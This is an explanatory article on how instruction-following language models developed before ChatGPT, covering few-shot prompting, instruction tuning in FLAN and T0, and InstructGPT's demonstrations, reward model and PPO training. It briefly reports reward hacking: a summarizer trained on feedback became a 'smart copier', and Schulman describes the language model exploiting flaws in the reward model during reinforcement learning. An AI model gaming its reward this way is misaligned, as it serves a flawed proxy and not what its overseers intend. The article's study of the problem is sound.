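# Instruction-following language models before ChatGPT and the role of chat in human feedback training

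## Why were early language models hard to instruct?

An instruction-following language model is a program that carries out written requests, such as answering a question or shortening a report. Many people first used one in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Earlier large language models already had much of its knowledge and fluency, but they often failed to do what a plain request asked. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere reduced this problem by training models further, first on examples of instructions being carried out and then on people's judgements of which response was better.

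It is less clear how much ChatGPT's conversational form contributed. John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led its creation, argued in an interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that chat made training easier. He said people have an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like, whereas "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" is a poorly defined task. Schulman was speaking from memory after ChatGPT's success, and much of the inside history of these systems comes from similar recollections.

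### What a base model learns

All of these systems start from a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more likely. To produce text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and repeats.

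*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, the best-known base model of its time. It had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on web pages, Wikipedia and books. Customers used it through OpenAI's API, a paid service for connecting software to the model, or through the Playground, a single text box whose contents the model continued. The training did not mark any text as an instruction or as a response to one.

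OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, an announcement of 27 January 2022, gives the standard example of a language model failing to follow an instruction. The prompt, or text given to the model, was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and three similar requests about relativity, the big bang theory and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had further trained on human demonstrations and judgements, began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw" and ended by saying that they sent the pictures back to earth for everyone to see.

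As an answer, GPT-3's output is useless. As a prediction it is quite reasonable: a line like that one, standing alone on a page, plausibly belongs to a worksheet or a list of essay topics, and the next line of such a list is another topic. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave this explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions*: the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." (The article's own paraphrase, that GPT-3 might explain gravity and relativity, is a little off. GPT-3 produced requests for explanations and explained nothing.)

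Another example about the moon shows why base models still looked knowledgeable. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan imagined giving a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was". "Neil Armstrong" is a good continuation because those words are the most likely to come next in the vast body of public English text. The user gets a fact because the sentence has a gap that the fact fills, unlike the request about the six-year-old.

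OpenAI chose the moon-landing example to advertise a new product, so it isn't evidence of how often GPT-3 failed in this way. But Schulman recalled similar behavior in his interview with Patel, saying that base models "basically do autocomplete" and might respond to a question with more questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed the problem to the training objective. They argued that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that making a model bigger does not in itself make it better at following instructions.

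### Prompting by example, and its price

Users worked around this problem by writing prompts whose most likely continuation was the text they wanted. They mainly used few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples of the task before the real case. To get a translation, a user would type several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then a new English sentence. Because the text was clearly a list of translations, the most likely next line was the French translation of the new sentence. To get an explanation of the moon landing for a child, a user could write two or three similar requests, each followed by an explanation, and end with the request about the moon landing. The examples changed only the text the model was continuing, not its parameters.

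Brown and colleagues measured how much examples in the prompt helped. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The last score was the best any system had reached under the same conditions, including models trained specially for such questions. On CoQA, where the questions form a conversation about a passage, examples raised the score less, from 81.5 to 85.0. Special training for a task typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples, so a prompt with a few dozen was much less work for a software developer.

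Writing examples into the prompt was tedious for someone who just wanted an explanation of the moon landing, and it didn't work reliably. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, enough for 10 to 100 examples in typical tests, and the examples left less room for the material the user wanted the model to work on. Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes a test in which a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 labeled film reviews as positive or negative. With two example reviews in the prompt, the negative one first, the model labeled 88.5% of the test reviews correctly. When the same two examples were in the opposite order, its accuracy was 51.3%, about the same as random guessing.

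*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that models of every size tested, including the largest then available, were sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. A good order for one model was not a good order for another, so users could not just reuse an order that had worked elsewhere. They could have tested different orders against known answers, but that takes more known answers than a true few-shot setting provides. The paper's method instead picks promising orders by using text that the model generates itself, and it improved results by 13% in relative terms across eleven classification tasks.

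Long Ouyang, who worked on InstructGPT, said in a talk that it took "a surprising amount of work" to make the original models dependable enough for commercial use, and that sometimes no amount was enough (Andresen, 2022, *OpenAI's InstructGPT*). Few-shot prompts helped somewhat. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, people preferred InstructGPT's output to that of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to that of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. The same researchers reported that customers seldom sent instruction-like prompts to the regular GPT-3 models. This is consistent with users having learned that bare instructions failed, though some may simply have wanted continuations.

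Early language models were hard to instruct partly because requests can be ambiguous. Brown and colleagues pointed out that an instruction without examples can be "unfairly hard" even for a person. Someone asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" still has to guess which columns to include. An example shows which columns are wanted, even if nobody thought to specify them. To do well without examples, a model needs some idea of what people usually mean, and the training methods below are ways to teach it that.

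### The training steps in words

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations, which are responses that people write for the model to imitate. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but from a much smaller collection of texts in which a good response always follows the request. After enough demonstrations, a response becomes the likely continuation of a request, and the user no longer has to add context to the prompt to get one.

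Comparing responses takes less effort than writing a demonstration, because a person only has to read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. People paid to write demonstrations and make comparisons are called labelers. Their judgements are far too slow and expensive to guide a training run directly, so researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is trained to give the preferred response a higher number than the rejected one.

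Reinforcement learning then improves the first model. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In most early work on language, this algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Researchers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The human feedback comes from the labelers' comparisons, so their mistakes and shortcuts also affect the scores.

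### Human feedback before 2021

RLHF took its modern form in research on simulated robots and Atari video games, not language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained robots and game players without showing them the usual score. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. After 700 choices, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari results, from 5,500 choices, were more mixed. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, though nobody had a ready formula for that behavior.

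This work reduced the amount of human feedback needed, since people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. It also produced some early evidence about what people find easy to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Very short clips were inefficient to judge because viewers needed time to understand the situation. In the game Qbert, the system never got past the first level on human feedback, and they thought this might be because short clips of that game are confusing. Feedback also had to continue during training. When they collected it only at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly.

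*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used expert demonstrations to train the system before people compared its behavior. A system that starts by acting at random gives people little worth comparing, and imitating an expert first gives it a more useful starting point. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT in the same order.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) brought the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which preceded GPT-3. The first tasks were to continue a book excerpt in a particular style, either with a cheerful tone or with vivid physical description. Labelers chose the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The researchers also subtracted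 a penalty from the reward whenever the model moved far from its starting point, because a model trained only to maximize the reward soon writes incoherent text.

Ziegler and colleagues got worse results on summarization. After 60,000 comparisons, their model had become what they called a "smart copier", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and the training had then rewarded copying. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with the labelers only 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time.

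Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, treated this as a problem of managing people as much as training models. They wrote detailed instructions, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. When comparing pairs of summaries, labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries beat the human-written summaries in 61% of judgements, while a model ten times larger, trained by imitation alone, beat them in 43%.

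Some of that success came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their results by only about five percentage points. Stiennon and colleagues also explained that imitation falls short because it does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, and because it teaches the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones.

All of this training was for narrow tasks. The summarizer generalized to news articles without having trained on any, but it still only summarized. Its labelers knew they were judging a summary and what a good one should contain. A request typed into GPT-3 could be for anything, so anyone judging the response first had to work out what the writer had wanted. The systems in the table below applied human feedback, instructions, or both to this wider range of requests.

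| Date | System | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Base model that users steered with prompts |
| January 2021 | First instruct models (OpenAI) | Versions of GPT-3 on the API, with training on demonstrations only |
| July 2021 | Codex (OpenAI) | GPT model with further training on computer code |
| September 2021 | FLAN (Google) | Model with training on academic language tasks restated as instructions |
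| October 2021 | T0 (BigScience) | Open research model built on a similar idea |
| December 2021 | WebGPT (OpenAI) | GPT-3 with a text-based web browser, for answering questions |
| January 2022 | LaMDA paper (Google) | Model specialized for open-ended conversation |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | GPT-3 after RLHF; became the default on the API |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | Chat model with RLHF on comparisons made during conversations |
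| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | Public chatbot with internet search |
| September 2022 | Sparrow (DeepMind) | Chat model with human feedback on explicit rules |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Public chat assistant with RLHF |

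## How far did training on rewritten language tasks go?

Researchers in natural language processing had spent years building datasets for translation, sentiment, question answering and other tasks, and these could serve as demonstrations. Each dataset pairs inputs with correct outputs, and researchers had normally trained a separate model on each. In 2021 several groups began to rewrite these tasks as plain requests and train one model on dozens of them together. They then tested the model on kinds of task they had kept out of its training. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) called this method instruction tuning. It used no human preferences, and the instructions were almost the only new text anyone had to write.

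### From dataset items to requests

Suppose a dataset of film reviews contains the review "A warm and funny film" with the label "positive". To turn such items into requests, researchers write templates, which are fixed wordings with gaps for the parts of an item. Different templates can turn the same item into quite different requests, using answers already in the dataset. One template asks "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" and adds the review, and the model learns to respond "positive". Another reverses the task by asking for a positive film review, and the model learns to respond "A warm and funny film".

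Wei and colleagues at Google wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets and named the resulting model FLAN. When a question had a fixed set of answers, they listed those answers at the end of the prompt. Earlier tests had instead compared the probabilities of answers such as "yes" and "no", which can mislead because a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes.

A model trained on one collection of film reviews will probably do well on another, but that is little evidence that it can follow instructions. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and left the whole cluster being tested out of the training. To test natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they removed every inference dataset, along with the paraphrase datasets because these were too similar. They trained a separate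 copy of the model for each cluster they tested.

### Gains on unseen tasks

Natural Instructions, an early project of this kind, reused existing instructions as well as existing data. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, collected the directions that the makers of nine datasets had given to their crowd workers. These were much fuller than FLAN's one-sentence instructions, with a definition of the task, things to avoid, and examples of good and bad answers. Mishra and colleagues split the directions into 61 small tasks, trained BART, a 140-million-parameter model, on 49 of them, and tested it on the other 12. They scored the output with ROUGE-L, which measures its overlap with a reference answer on a scale up to 100. BART scored 13 when trained and tested without instructions and 32 with them. Models trained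 separately on each task's own data averaged 66, so the instructions closed a bit over a third of the gap.

The most useful part of an instruction varied with the task. For classification, a one-line prompt scored 7, adding examples raised this to 14, and adding a definition raised it to 50. For writing questions about a text, examples helped more than a definition. Mishra and colleagues thought this was because a model can easily mimic a few sample questions, but a few samples don't show the boundary between two classes.

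They also reported that BART beat GPT-3, which scored 24 despite being over a thousand times larger. But the instructions included examples of wrong answers, and when the researchers removed these, GPT-3 came out ahead. Its score rose to 44, while BART's rose only to 35. The researchers ran GPT-3 through an OpenAI engine named "davinci-instruct", so it probably wasn't the plain base model.

FLAN applied the method to a model of 137 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, the tuned model beat GPT-3, also without examples, on 20 of 25 datasets. The comparison with FLAN's base model is more informative, because the two models differ only in the instruction tuning. The table below uses results from Wei and colleagues, who gave the base model five examples in its prompt, or ten for trivia. The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and the others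 are percentages of correct answers.

| Unseen task | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| French to English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Inference (ANLI, first round) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

For sentiment, translation and trivia, instruction tuning improved results by almost exactly as much as a few worked examples had. This spares users from writing examples, but it suggests that the base model could already do the tasks. Inference was different, at least on ANLI, where instruction tuning helped but giving the base model examples did not. On SNLI, another inference dataset, the base model with examples scored well above FLAN, 54.7 to 43.0. The first column may be a little unfair to the base model, since Wei and colleagues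 gave it prompts that other researchers had optimized for GPT-3.

Practice on many tasks doesn't seem to explain the gains by itself. Wei and colleagues trained one version of their model on bare pairs such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court.", with no indication that the task was translation. Another version saw only the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did substantially worse on unseen tasks than the version trained on requests such as "Please translate this sentence to French". Mishra and colleagues found something similar with BART. Adding more training tasks improved its results on new tasks when it trained with instructions, but made no real difference when it trained without them.

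### Did small models benefit?

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The two largest improved on unseen tasks, but the three smaller ones got worse. The researchers suggested that learning about 40 tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large one had enough left over to learn to follow instructions in general.

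A month later, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) got the opposite result in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They trained a single 11-billion-parameter model, T0, and held out four kinds of task at once: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and working out which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from those tasks, though GPT-3 was about sixteen times larger. A 3-billion-parameter version also improved with training, as BART had with far fewer parameters.

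Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement. First, T0 started from T5, a model that had learned to restore missing words in a text before it learned to continue one. Earlier research had found this kind of pretraining much more effective. Second, T0's prompts were more varied. An open call brought in 36 contributors from 24 institutions, who were allowed to be creative. For a dataset of paired questions from the website Quora, one contributor wrote as an administrator of the site who wants to know whether to merge two posts. Adding more prompts per dataset improved T0's results, whereas Wei and colleagues had found it made a negligible difference to FLAN. Nobody tested the two explanations separately, but FLAN's result doesn't hold for small models in general.

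Training on varied prompts also addressed the sensitivity to wording that had made GPT-3 hard to use. Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 an inference test in ten wordings. It got 58.8% right with the wording that Brown and colleagues had published, but its median with the other nine was 53%, close to guessing. Training T0 on more prompts per dataset generally narrowed the spread of its scores across wordings, but adding more datasets did not do so consistently.

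Instructions could hurt performance when a task already looked like ordinary text. In the HellaSwag test, a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short passage, which is close to what a base model already does. T0's median score on this test was 33.65% with instructions and 57.93% without them. FLAN had the same weakness, beating its base model on only three of seven tasks testing common sense and pronoun reference, most of which were phrased as unfinished text.

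### More tasks

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) then collected far more tasks for *Super-NaturalInstructions*. The 1,616 tasks came from 88 contributors and covered 76 task types and 55 languages. The team trained Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, on 757 tasks and tested it on 119 unseen tasks in English. Each prompt contained a definition and two worked examples. Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 on ROUGE-L, against 45.0 for plain GPT-3. A model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3. Tk-Instruct's gap to that model was proportionally much smaller than the one Mishra and colleagues had found a year before, though the tasks were different and the model was much larger.

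Wang and colleagues found that the number of tasks mattered much more than the number of items per task. Scores rose by a similar amount each time they multiplied the number of training tasks, but stopped improving at about 64 items per task. More tasks could also make up for a smaller model: a smaller T5 trained on 757 tasks did about as well as a 3-billion-parameter one trained on 128. In 2022, Chung and colleagues at Google applied the approach to PaLM, a much larger model than FLAN's, and named the result Flan-PaLM.

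T0 did badly in the same test, scoring 32.3. Its base model scored 30.2, and a program that copied the answer from one of the worked examples scored 28.5. Wang and colleagues suspected that their long, formal instructions were too unlike the prompts T0 was trained on. They saw a similar effect in their own models, where a model trained only on definitions could not handle prompts that contained only examples, and vice versa. So even among academic tasks, a model could learn to follow one style of instruction without learning to follow instructions in general.

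### The test on real requests

All of these results came from academic datasets, most of which have short answers that a program can check. A model can score well on them and still be a poor source of answers. Sanh and colleagues reported that T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, replied "yes" to both "Is the earth flat?" and "Do vaccines cause autism?"

Ouyang and colleagues tested the method on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They fine-tuned one copy of the full-size GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's collection and another on about a million from T0's. From each run they kept the version that their reward model scored highest, which should have helped in a test of labelers' preferences. Labelers then rated the quality of responses to the customers' prompts from 1 to 7. Both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot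 prompt, but worse than OpenAI's supervised model, which had trained on demonstrations for only about 13,000 prompts.

The direct comparisons were more lopsided. Labelers preferred InstructGPT, which was trained on demonstrations and then on human feedback, to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Against the supervised model, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues described the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than the supervised model, which understates the gap.

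Their main explanation was that academic datasets favor tasks with answers that are easy to score automatically. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Training a model to label film reviews does little to prepare it to write a customer a short story about a bear at the beach. They also thought academic datasets contain too little variety, especially in the kinds of input real users would care about. A million examples can still cover a fairly narrow range of requests if they come from a few dozen datasets.

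The test favored OpenAI's data because the test prompts, like most of the training prompts, came from people trying out earlier instruct models in the Playground. Ouyang and colleagues kept the customers in the test separate from those in the training data, but the kinds of request were the same. The labelers also came from the team that had written the demonstrations. The researchers noted that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and the same concern applies to the FLAN and T0 models. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the original team's tastes are unlikely to explain the main result. However, using new labelers doesn't correct for the choice of prompts.

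On the 119 English tasks that Wang and colleagues had set aside for testing, InstructGPT scored 52.1 to Tk-Instruct's 62.0, despite having about sixteen times as many parameters. This test had its own bias, because Tk-Instruct had trained on instructions in exactly the same format. The tasks also lean towards short responses, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted long ones. Each model did best on the kind of request it had trained on, so neither test can establish which training data is better in general.

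For a public assistant, though, OpenAI's test was the more relevant of the two. It favored OpenAI's models because their training data came from people using the product, but a company that wants to serve those people has good reason to train on their requests. The result is weaker evidence for the benefit of training on human preferences. The supervised model was trained without comparisons and still beat the FLAN and T0 models, so much of their deficit must have come from the choice of prompts and demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues expected the most broadly capable model to combine user requests with rewritten language tasks.

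### New skills or a new format?

Demonstrations for 13,000 prompts could do more than a million examples, and 64 items per task could be enough. One explanation for these surprising results is that the base model already has the skills, and instruction tuning mostly teaches it when to use them and what a response should look like. Zhou and colleagues proposed a strong version of this in 2023, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

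Several kinds of evidence support the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists studies in which researchers adapted base models to hard tasks with a few training examples, changes to a few parameters, or a well-designed prompt and no training. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who compared models' next-token probabilities before and after tuning. Tuning mostly changed style, such as the use of transitional words, while the factual content came from the base model. FLAN's results for sentiment, translation and trivia fit this account well.

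The hypothesis does not explain everything that tuning changes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to isolate the superficial part of what a tuned model had learned and add it to the base model. This made the base model's output safe and less toxic, but the model still did not match the fully tuned one on GSM, a set of school mathematics problems, or on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Tuning had changed more than style, though these experiments do not show that instructions, rather than other parts of the later training, were responsible.

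Some of the dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* points out that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" precisely, so supporters could cite different findings as evidence and critics could choose definitions that made the hypothesis fail. For example, if a base model translates well with five examples in its prompt but badly with none, whether it has the skill of translation depends on the definition.

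Instruction tuning can substantially change how a model processes text without adding any knowledge. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examines the circuit, or group of internal components, that comes into play when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in pretraining. Tuning left this circuit in place but changed how strongly it acted. A short false claim in the prompt was less likely to change a tuned model's answer, but a fluent false passage still did. Tuning seems to have changed how the models used existing components, with effects well beyond tone or layout. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) likewise reports that tuning changes how models process repeated information, and cites earlier work in which tuning altered models' internal representations.

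Some practical evidence also suggests that following instructions is separable from knowing things. Researchers often train one model on responses written by another, and those responses reflect both the other model's knowledge and its ability to follow instructions. The method in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) generates responses by amplifying the difference between a tuned model's predictions and those of its base model, which reduces the influence of the knowledge they share. These responses were better training data for instruction following.

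Instruction tuning is still a standard step in training language models, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the foundation for RLHF.

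## How was InstructGPT trained, and what did it achieve?

OpenAI had already trained a summarizer with demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, it applied the same steps to any request an API customer might make. This required many realistic instructions, but GPT-3's users rarely wrote any.

### Where the prompts came from

Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to write the first prompts. For some, labelers could choose any tasks, as long as they were varied. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" with a few tweets and their labels. Labelers based the rest on uses that customers had described when applying for API access.

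OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on labelers' responses to these prompts and released the result in beta on its API in January 2021. Because this model accepted instructions, people typed them in the Playground, and OpenAI used their prompts to train later models. Each time someone switched to an instruct model there, a message warned that OpenAI might train on their prompts. Ouyang and colleagues didn't use prompts from products that customers had built on the API, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. They also removed personal information from the training prompts and kept at most about 200 prompts per organization.

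The table below shows how contractors classified the prompts collected for the reward model. The examples are paraphrases of ones the researchers invented to resemble real prompts.

| Use | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List ten science fiction books to read next |
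| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation with a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is, from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5% | An unfinished or unclear request |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of a story in the prompt |
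| Extraction | 1.9% | List all the place names in an article |

Few of the prompts were chat, and these looked quite different from a ChatGPT conversation because customers had to write them as scripts in the Playground. One sample prompt describes a friendly AI assistant, gives a short exchange in which a person asks to cancel a subscription, and stops where the assistant's reply should start. Chat prompts averaged 386 tokens, compared with 130 for generation prompts, probably because each one had to include the character description and the conversation so far.

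Some people also kept writing prompts suited to a completion model. About 15% of the reward model's training prompts gave the start of a text, such as a story, for the model to continue. Over 96% of the data was in English.

### Writing demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies people to label training data. To screen candidates, researchers tested whether they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were best, and graded the responses candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. Those hired got training and detailed instructions, and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

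Their work went into three sets of training data:

| Training step | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Customers supplied most of the prompts for the later steps, but only about one in nine of the prompts with demonstrations. The figure of 11,295 also overstates the number of different instructions, because when a labeler had written an instruction with several worked examples, the researchers turned it into several training items, each with a different selection of the examples. The demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for labelers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

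The supervised model beat models trained on the FLAN and T0 data when tested on customers' prompts, even though it had learned mostly from tasks that labelers had written. Access to real requests therefore can't fully explain its advantage.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised model for 16 passes over the demonstrations. After the first pass, it became worse at predicting the exact wording of demonstrations it had not seen, which is usually a reason to stop training. They continued because its responses kept improving, according to both labelers' ratings and the reward model's scores.

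### Turning rankings into a score

To create training data for the reward model, labelers read between four and nine responses to the same prompt. They rated each one from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set. A ranking provides a comparison for every pair of responses, which makes good use of the labeler's reading time. Ranking four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst gives six comparisons: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. Ranking nine responses gives 36.

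The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a new final layer, which produced a single number instead of next-token probabilities. Its training minimized this loss:

$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the response that the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the other response in the pair. The score that the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$ is $r_\theta(x,y)$. $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $E$ is the average over that set. $K$ is the number of responses in the ranking, so $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which the loss uses as the probability that a labeler would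 prefer $y_w$.

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73. The labeler did prefer A, so the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, using the natural logarithm. If the labeler had preferred B, the difference would have been −1 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the other one.

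If C scores 0 and D scores −1, the average loss over the six pairs is 0.21. Pairs with scores further apart have smaller losses, 0.13 for a difference of 2 and 0.05 for a difference of 3. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the differences between scores. The researchers therefore shifted the scale so that labelers' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

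The six comparisons overlap because each response appears in three of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training data that did not hold for new data. They fixed this by training on all the comparisons from one prompt together, which also reduced computation because the model had to process each response only once.

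OpenAI's researchers also tried a 175-billion-parameter reward model, but its training could be unstable and it greatly increased the compute needed for the next step, reinforcement learning. To check whether the scores reflected particular people's tastes, they divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of labelers in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another only at about the same rate.

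### Optimizing the score

In the final step, the model received a customer's prompt, wrote one response, and got a score from the reward model. The episode then ended, so the training rewarded single responses and never the course of a conversation. There were 256,000 episodes, using each of the roughly 31,000 prompts about eight times. The training tried to maximize this objective:

$$\mathrm{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\Big[\log \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\Big]$$

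The parameters of the model in training are $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that this model responds to prompt $x$ with $y$. The probability of the same response under the supervised model that training started from is $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$. The first average is over $D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}$, the customers' prompts paired with responses that the model in training writes. The second is over $D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$, the text that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, so $x$ there is a piece of ordinary text. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the added terms.

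The first term, $r_\theta(x,y)$, is the reward model's score. The formula then subtracts a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. Even a value this small can have a significant effect, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If training has made each token in a 100-token response twice as likely, the logarithm is 100 × 0.69, or 69, and the penalty is about 1.4, which would more than cancel A's one-point lead over B in the example above.

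The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what labelers want. John Schulman, a coauthor of the InstructGPT paper, said on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL that after a little reinforcement learning, the language model has exploited some of the reward model's flaws, and the scores may no longer be accurate for the kind of response it now writes. The remedy is to collect new comparisons of those responses, retrain the reward model, and repeat. InstructGPT's training did this to a limited extent. Most of its comparisons were between responses from supervised models, and some were between responses from models trained with PPO.

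The last term, with $\gamma$ set to 27.8, continues the model's pretraining by rewarding it for giving a high probability to ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues called models trained without this term "PPO" and models trained with it "PPO-ptx". InstructGPT normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

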